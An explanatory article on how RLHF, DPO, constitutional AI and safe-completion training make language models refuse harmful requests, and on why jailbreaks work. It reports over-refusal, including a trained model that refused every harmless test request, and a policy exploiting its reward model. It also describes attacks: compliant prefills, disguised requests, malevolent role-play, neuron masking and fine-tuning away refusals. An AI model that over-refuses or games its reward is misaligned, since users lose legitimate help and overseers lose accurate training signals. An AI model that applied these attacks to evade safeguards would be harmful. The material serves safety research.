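# RLHF as a safety mechanism, how jailbreaks get past it, and the search for aggression neurons

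## What safety training is meant to prevent, and the parts of a model it acts on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a reward model learned from those comparisons scores new ones, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Companies use RLHF to make chatbots more useful, and they also rely on it for safety, because a model trained this way will usually refuse to help with, say, building a bomb. Users and researchers nevertheless keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the model to answer anyway. A smaller group of researchers looks inside models for the individual components that produce harmful text or suppress it, and in 2025 one team reported finding "aggression neurons".

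Safety training comes late in a model's development. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. This produces a base model, which a program can use to write by picking a token from the model's predictions, adding it to the text and repeating. This procedure does not separate good text from bad. Developers filter out some harmful material beforehand, but the rest includes threats, fraud and a lot of dangerous chemistry, and a model that predicts such text well can also continue it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that a language model can continue any input, and that OpenAI's models act as an assistant because the company trained them further on text laid out as conversations.

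Refusals are also text, so a base model can produce them before any safety training, and small differences in wording can decide whether it refuses or complies. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fixed the first few characters of a base model's answers to harmful requests and to harmless ones in similar language. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both kinds of request, including a harmless one about stopping a Python process. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe requests after one and 0.2% after the other. Safety training therefore has to make refusal likely where it is appropriate, and keep it likely when someone changes the text that precedes it.

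It is hard to decide which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. A model that refused everything would avoid the harm but be useless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the conduct and character the company wants from its Claude models, states that unhelpfulness "is never trivially 'safe'". Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as in the Python example, is usually called over-refusal. A low rate of harmful answers therefore means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the model refused.

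### Three aims under one name

"Safety" in this literature can mean that a model refuses to assist harm, that it avoids toxic or hostile language, or that it does not act harmfully when nobody has asked it to. Writers often conflate these, but a model can fail in one sense without failing in the others. Instructions for poisoning a neighbour can be polite throughout. A villain's threats in a novel are hostile but hurt no one, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude switch on depictions of violence for fiction. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop", which does harm without any hostile language or harmful request.

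Anthropic distinguishes instructed behaviour, which a user or business explicitly requests, from uninstructed behaviour, which rests on the model's own judgement. It also distinguishes harm the model does directly from harm it facilitates, where a third party freely does the damage. In Anthropic's comparison, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to someone who later breaks into a house. Refusals to assist harm mostly concern instructed, facilitated harm. Unprompted misconduct is uninstructed and often direct, and Anthropic generally holds it to a stricter standard. Hostile language fits these categories less well, since a model can insult a user unprompted or write an insult on request.

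OpenAI sorts risks differently, into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and only harmful instructions are handled mainly through refusal. The company also worries about models acting unprompted, even with good intentions. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a 2026 OpenAI commentary, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

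Success on one test of unprompted conduct also does not guarantee success on another. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas resembling their test for agentic misalignment, meaning harmful conduct by a model acting on its own. Misconduct became rarer on that test, but separate automated audits showed no improvement. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of admirable AIs generalized better. Jailbreak research and the neuron studies deal almost entirely with assistance in harm and with hostile language, so unprompted action is covered only briefly below.

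Even hostility and assistance with harm are sometimes mixed together in practice. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to "aggressive" content in several languages, but its aggressive texts come from a collection built around harmful uses of technology, which is closer to assistance with harm than to hostility. A result about "aggression" can concern either, and readers have to check the texts used to know which.

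### Jailbreaks and what an attacker can reach

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it was trained to withhold. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user and attacks it through prompts. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on another person's behalf. Jailbreakers aim to misuse the model, and NIST lists RLHF among the restrictions they have to get around.

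How much an attacker can do depends on access. A person with query access can send prompts and read replies. Some services also help an attacker by letting users adjust how randomly the model samples its words or see the probabilities behind them. A person with what NIST calls model control can change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download. Some companies sell limited control of closed models through fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further on their own examples without seeing its weights.

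A company that keeps its model's weights private can put filters around the model. Once the weights are public, a user can leave out those filters and try to remove the safety training itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore concludes that a safeguard applied to a trained open-weight model has to survive adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who wants to remove the safeguard. Researchers are trying to build safeguards whose removal would require something closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning, but so far they have found this hard to do robustly.

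Switching off neurons requires control over the model's internal computation, which a person typing into a chatbot does not have. Anyone who has that control over an open-weight model could instead fine-tune the refusals away, so neuron editing adds less as an attack than it might seem to. The neuron studies are mainly useful as evidence about how safety training works. Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it, though, since NIST notes that attack prompts developed with full access to an open model can also work on closed ones.

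### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of a few dozen layers with the same design. For every token, the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

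A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which gathers information from other positions in the text: at the word "it", for example, attention can bring in material from the noun that "it" refers to. The second comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list (four times as long in the classic design), passes every entry through a function that flattens negative values to zero or nearly so, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer turns a token's vector $h$ into $h'$ as follows:

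$$\tilde h = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h, H), \qquad a = f(W_1 \tilde h), \qquad h' = \tilde h + W_2\, a$$

Here $H$ stands for the vectors of this token and the earlier ones, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two matrices, and $f$ is the flattening function. A neuron, in the sense that matters for this subject, is one entry of the long list $a$. The last step shows what a neuron does, because the product $W_2\,a$ is a sum with one term for each neuron:

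$$W_2\, a = \sum_u a_u\, w_u$$

Neuron $u$ has a fixed direction $w_u$, a column of $W_2$, and its activation $a_u$ sets how much of that direction the layer adds to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Meta used in several of these studies, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. That is about 459,000 neurons in all, so one per cent of them is more than 4,500.

Basu and colleagues count a neuron as active on a token when its value is above zero, as do Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the study that announced the aggression neurons. This convention is convenient but coarse, because it treats a faint response like a strong one. Most recent open models also multiply each neuron's value by a second reading of the same vector, which can be negative, so an active neuron may push either way along its direction. Counting activity shows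 when a neuron responds, but not how the response affects the next word.

### Switching neurons off and overwriting them

A neuron that activates on threats but not on recipes may help the model write threats. It may equally detect them, perhaps as a step towards a refusal, or respond to an incidental feature such as exclamation marks. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

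Masking, the simplest intervention, sets $a_u$ to zero for the chosen neurons, which removes their terms from the sum above. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the masking does. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, later layers still receive what the other neurons and the attention steps have written, without the masked neurons' contributions. (The equations that Lee and colleagues print leave out these additions, which makes it look as if everything must pass through each layer, but the models they tested do have them.) Masking a neuron that pushes the model towards hostile text should make such text rarer, while masking one that holds it back should make it more common.

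Activation patching replaces the values of chosen neurons with values recorded in another run, or in another model of the same shape. For example, a researcher could give the same harmful request to a model before and after safety training, then copy a few hundred neurons' values from the trained version into the untrained one. If the untrained version starts to refuse, those neurons carry some of what the training added. Lee and colleagues use a rougher version of this method, which they call "activation". They record each selected neuron's average value while the model processes aggressive text, then hold the neuron at that average while the model answers their test questions. The value therefore stays the same in every context, whereas activation patching uses the value recorded at a particular point in a particular text.

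Researchers can also act on the residual stream directly. Basu and colleagues subtract the average residual stream activation on aggressive text from the average on harmless text, and add a multiple of the difference to the stream when their chosen neurons become too active. They also turn those neurons down partway, because setting them to zero shifts the model abruptly away from its normal state. In their experience, suppression alone tends to produce degenerate or evasive text.

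A masking experiment that sets thousands of neurons to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so its behaviour may change because of general damage, regardless of what those neurons do. The standard check is a matched random control, in which the researcher zeroes an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, ideally from the same layers. If this has the same effect, the effect can't be attributed to the particular neurons chosen in the original experiment.

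Lee and colleagues contrast their study with earlier research, most of which, they write, observed from outside how jailbreaks get past safety mechanisms such as RLHF. They say too little of it had asked whether neurons inside a model "directly govern aggression". The gap is narrower than this suggests, since they themselves cite two 2024 studies on the internal workings of safety, one of them a search for "safety neurons", and others had by then examined what preference training does to neurons that promote toxic text. Lee and colleagues also call RLHF an external measure. It does score only finished answers, but it works by changing the model's weights, which can include the matrices that define the neurons.

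Whether aggression neurons exist and govern aggression has to be tested. Showing that neurons govern aggression takes much more than showing that they fire selectively. Masking them should make aggressive output less common, and increasing their activation should make it more common. The same changes to an equal number of random neurons should have neither effect, and the model should still be able to hold an ordinary conversation after the aggression neurons are altered.

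## How human judgements are turned into refusals

A base model sometimes refuses a harmful request and sometimes carries it out, and RLHF changes how likely each response is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Most later work builds on this method. People first write examples for the model to imitate, and the comparison of answers comes later.

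### From example answers to a score

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that about 40 contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The task is still to predict the next token, but every text is now a request followed by an answer that somebody approves of. A developer who wants refusals includes some among the examples. The resulting model refuses some of the time, and later training stages change how often.

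Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, which takes a long time. In the second stage, therefore, the starting model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs for each of about 33,000 prompts. If the prompt is a harmful request, one answer in a pair may be a refusal and the other a set of instructions. A person who prefers the refusal provides one small piece of evidence about what the model should refuse.

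The reward model is usually a copy of the starting model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To fit it, researchers assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

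$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, it minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

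If the reward model scores the chosen answer 4 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.02. If it scores the chosen answer 4 points below, the loss is about 4.02. Only the gap between scores is meaningful, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A gap of 4 in favour of refusing corresponds to judges who choose the refusal 98% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 to judges who choose it 62% of the time.

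People often disagree about which answer is better. Two InstructGPT contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. When judges split evenly over a pair, the reward model's loss is smallest if it gives both answers the same score, so its scores do not favour refusal. Judges may split because the choice is a matter of taste, or because half of them did not notice that the request was dangerous.

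### The training objective and its best solution

In the third stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm at the time was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. This stage needs no human labels, so adding prompts takes little human work. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts from customers, while Bai and colleagues used 137,000 from their comparison data and had a language model write another 369,000.

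Pushing the score as high as possible would be a mistake, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. Their scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model was starting to exploit errors specific to that reward model.

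The objective therefore includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution over answers. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\beta$ a positive number that sets the price. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

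The second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it, following earlier work, and a short calculation shows why it holds. Multiply each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the probabilities again add up to one:

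$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms containing $\pi_0$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

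The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is optimal, and an ideally trained model is the starting model with the probability of each answer reweighted according to its reward.

### What the formula predicts for a harmful request

Suppose that a starting model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time and complies 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all refusals get the same reward, that all compliant answers get the same lower reward, and that $\beta$ is 1. Dividing the formula for refusing by the formula for complying removes $Z$:

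$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}{\pi^*(\text{comply})} = \frac{0.4}{0.6}\; e^{\,r(\text{refuse}) - r(\text{comply})}$$

With a reward gap of 4, the odds of refusing become $0.667 \times 54.6 = 36.4$ to 1, so the model refuses about 97% of the time. If somebody disguises the request, and the reward model detects so little harm in it that the gap shrinks to 0.5, the odds fall to 1.1 to 1 and the model refuses about 52% of the time.

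The disguise can also work on the starting model, whose training data may include plenty of text in which people answer questions that look like this one. The table gives the refusal rates that the formula predicts if the starting model refuses 40% of the time and if it refuses 5%.

| Reward gap in favour of refusing | Starting model refuses 40% | Starting model refuses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 74% |
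| 0.5 | 52% | 8% |
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| −1 (the reward favours complying) | 20% | 2% |

Even an ideally trained model can therefore give harmful answers. The exponential factor is never zero, so any answer the starting model could give remains possible after training. In the favourable case, the model still complies about 2.7% of the time, so a user who samples a hundred independent answers has a 93% chance of getting at least one harmful one. Training also reduces harmful answers only where the reward model scores them below refusals. Where it scores both equally, the refusal rate does not change, and where it scores the compliant answer higher, training makes refusals rarer.

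Real training does not reach this optimum, and developers do not always set $\beta$ near 1. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, because the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, which lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. At the optimum, their setting would multiply the odds against a harmful answer by $e^{4000}$ for a gap of 4, so the model would practically never give one. Their training runs ended long before that, with the model still fairly close to where it began. A small $\beta$ also magnifies the reward model's mistakes as much as its correct judgements, so it does not help when a request's disguise removes the gap or reverses it.

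The formula treats an answer as a single unit, although the model writes it token by token, and in practice safety training changes mainly the first few words. The formula also does not show whether RLHF gives a model new abilities or makes it favour things it could already do. Bai and colleagues raised this question when they noticed that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They would expect this pattern if training changed the original model only slightly, and they conjectured that it might mark the stage at which RLHF only selects among existing behaviours.

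### Training on comparisons directly

RLHF requires developers to train a separate reward model and then sample answers from the language model throughout the last stage, which is expensive and can be unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both. It relies on the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward in terms of the trained and starting models. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

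$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO training as simpler and more stable.

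DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, so the worked example applies to it too. The comparisons, which can still come from people, determine which requests the model learns to refuse. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores the answers the model currently writes, including new kinds of bad answer that nobody has compared.

### The first attempts to train for harmlessness

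InstructGPT showed that RLHF does not by itself make a model refuse. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, because deciding when a model should decline involved difficult design choices that they left for later. In the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. The contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

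The effect on toxic language depended on the instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote far more of it than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could lead to harm. It had learned to do so because their comparisons rewarded doing what the user asked.

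Anthropic's project, which came out a month later, trained for harmlessness explicitly. Bai and colleagues gathered two sets of comparisons with models of 52 billion parameters. For the first, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the second, they did red-teaming, which means they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or assisting with something harmful, such as a bank robbery. At each step they chose the more harmful of two answers, so that the conversation would get worse and expose more of the model's weaknesses. The researchers then treated the other answer as the better one for training. The main collection contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A second round, with answers filtered by an early reward model, added 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. A third added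 22,000, all for helpfulness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other, because the most helpful reply to a would-be robber is also the most harmful. A reward model trained on both sets could learn to favour helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, and larger models did this better. Crowdworkers judged language models trained against the mixed reward model to be helpful, and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone.

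Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested how well such models resisted attacks. They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, with about 80% coming from about 50 of the workers. The workers did not know which of four types of model they were talking to. The first was a plain language model prompted with a single example conversation, and the second was prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 answers and showed the worker the two that a reward model considered least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

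The abstract reports that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow, while the other types show no such trend. The harmlessness reward model's scores support this, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The reward model's scores are weak evidence because, as the researchers note in a footnote, RLHF had trained the models to raise them. The attackers' ratings have problems too. When three other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement among all four raters was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when they only had to separate successes from failures.

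Across all the models, attackers considered about 35% of their attempts successful. The models that picked the best of 16 answers were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because those models gave evasive replies. The researchers also knew that crowdworkers had missed some kinds of attack. In their own informal tests, they could get harmful text from the RLHF model by having it play a malevolent character, an approach absent from the published data. They were also unsure whether workers without a background in chemistry or weapons could tell if an answer about drugs or bombs was actually dangerous, and a reward model cannot learn that distinction from the comparisons of workers who cannot make it.

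### Why models learned to refuse too much

A language model can get a good harmlessness score just by recognising that a request looks harmful and replying that it can't answer. Being helpful is harder, because each question needs a different answer. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

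The way they collected their data made this worse. Workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer, so after the first exchange the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone with bad intentions. The models learned what to avoid, but not how to explain an objection or talk someone out of a plan, a skill the researchers called "hostage negotiation". Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. Bai and colleagues recommended having workers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

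OpenAI had a more extreme case. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had experienced annotators follow detailed instructions to rate four answers to each of several thousand harmful and harmless prompts. The first model they trained on these ratings got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The annotators had followed the instructions, but the data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless prompts, so the reward model did not learn to penalise them. In the terms of the worked example, the gap favoured refusal on both kinds of request.

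The researchers then repaired the data, and the resulting model produced no unsafe content in a blind evaluation by team members. But it answered only 84.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 98.1% for a model trained on helpfulness alone. These percentages can't be taken as typical of chatbots, because many of the harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words.

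### AI feedback and written rules

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a company that changes its policy may have to collect them again. They can also contain mistakes. For example, some of OpenAI's annotators preferred answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. Both companies therefore tried writing down what they wanted and having a language model apply it.

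In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with 16 short principles. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then had the model criticise each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, up to four times. Finally, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers to produce their starting model.

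For the reinforcement learning stage, the starting model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second language model evaluated which better satisfied one of the principles. Its probabilities for the two options served as the label. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF. Human judgement still determined what counted as helpful, but for harm it was now expressed in the wording of the principles instead of in individual comparisons.

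Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human comparisons for both goals, and it was almost never evasive. But the evaluation somewhat favoured the new model. The human comparisons came from the earlier project, whose workers had often rewarded evasive answers, while the people who judged the finished models had instructions to prefer an explained objection to an evasion. After too much training, the new model lectured users harshly or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

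Principles as general as "choose the less harmful answer" leave a great deal to the model that applies them. The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues are more specific. They divide the policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it provides what the user asked for. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model that knows only about helpfulness:

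$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

A fitting procedure sets the weights so that, for a request the model should decline, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above an answer with the forbidden content. For a harmless request, answers rank above refusals. The researchers had to label only 518 answers by hand, which they used to adjust the grading model's instructions. The grading model has to be capable, since the largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

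The table below compares the three models that Mu and colleagues trained. The first two columns of results come from the blind evaluation by team members, and the last comes from an automatic check of the models' answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

| Source of the safety signal | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Answers to unsafe WildChat prompts without unsafe content |
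|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Training with the rules nearly eliminated over-refusal but allowed more unsafe answers. On the WildChat prompts, 4% of the rule-trained model's answers contained unsafe content, against 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. The automatic check used the same kind of statements as the training, which might have favoured the rule-trained model, but two independent classifiers ranked the models in the same order. Mu and colleagues summarise the results in a single score that weights safety and usefulness equally, and the rule-trained model scores higher. A developer who worries more about rare, severe harm could reasonably prefer the human ratings, or change the mixture of prompts, which also shifted the balance between safety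 and usefulness.

### From refusing requests to judging answers

All these methods teach a model to recognise requests that it should refuse, but some requests don't show clearly whether it should. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that put the purpose more bluntly, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases. Many questions about biology and computer security are similar, since a student and an attacker may ask them in the same words.

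OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe completion, rewards an answer for being as helpful as possible without giving dangerous help. It builds on an earlier method that trains models to reason about a written policy before they answer. The supervised examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores how safe the answer is, $s$, and another how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

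$$r = h \cdot s$$

The reward here is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, while a general one scores 0.6 and 1. The detailed answer gets a reward of 0.2 and the general one gets 0.6. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets little reward because it hardly helps. Pointing the user to a legitimate alternative counts as helpful, so the model can still get a good reward when it has to decline. If the scores were added, as in the rule-based method, a very helpful answer could in principle make up for being unsafe, but multiplying them prevents this when the safety score is zero.

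Grading the answer itself addresses part of the problem with disguised requests. Rewording a question can make the user's intention look innocent, but it does not make a dangerous answer less dangerous. A grader that examines the answer should therefore keep a large reward gap where one that relies on apparent intention would not. It still has to recognise the danger, which may be difficult if the answer is technical. Intention also still matters under OpenAI's revised policy. If a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even a question it would otherwise answer in general terms.

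To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and ran them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model's answers were safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Graders also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model scored slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous requests and more than a point higher on malicious ones. Some of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

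Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models on prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the other model, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers but only 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new method may not account for all of this improvement, although the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

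OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card, a document published with the release that describes its testing, that all the GPT-5 models use safe completions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers, who train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, went through substantial post-training to align its behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic does not specify in that statement how much of the training signal comes from human comparisons and how much from models that apply the written text.

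## Why safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer

A language model writes each token to follow the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with an offer of help will probably go on to help. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training relies heavily on this effect. It changes the model's predictions much more for the first few tokens of an answer than for later ones, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

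### Comparing models before and after safety training

Qi and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, two open-weight models that were each released in a base version and an aligned version, meaning one with safety training. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The aligned Llama model began with the refusal phrases "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

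To see where training had changed the predictions, the researchers needed harmful answers, which the aligned models would rarely write. They generated some with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran each one through both versions of a model. At every position $t$ they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

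Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. The aligned and base models disagreed much more over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. The aligned Llama model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

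They also tried the reverse, starting the base models' answers with a refusal. Without a supplied opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With a short refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase. A stock phrase isn't enough to make a base model safe, however. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, an apologetic opening made a base model refuse harmless requests too. Safety training still has to teach a base model when to begin a refusal, even though the model can already complete one.

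Much newer models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, supplied compliant openings to 50 open-weight models from six providers. Nearly all the models gave a harmful answer to almost every request under at least one opening, and even the resistant Qwen3-Next Thinking did so for 75% of requests. These figures allow 115 attempts per request, which helps the attacker even when no opening is supplied; DeepSeek-R1 complied with 83% of requests that way. But Kimi-K2-Thinking complied with over 90% of requests under the most effective type of opening alone, though it was among the best at refusing without one.

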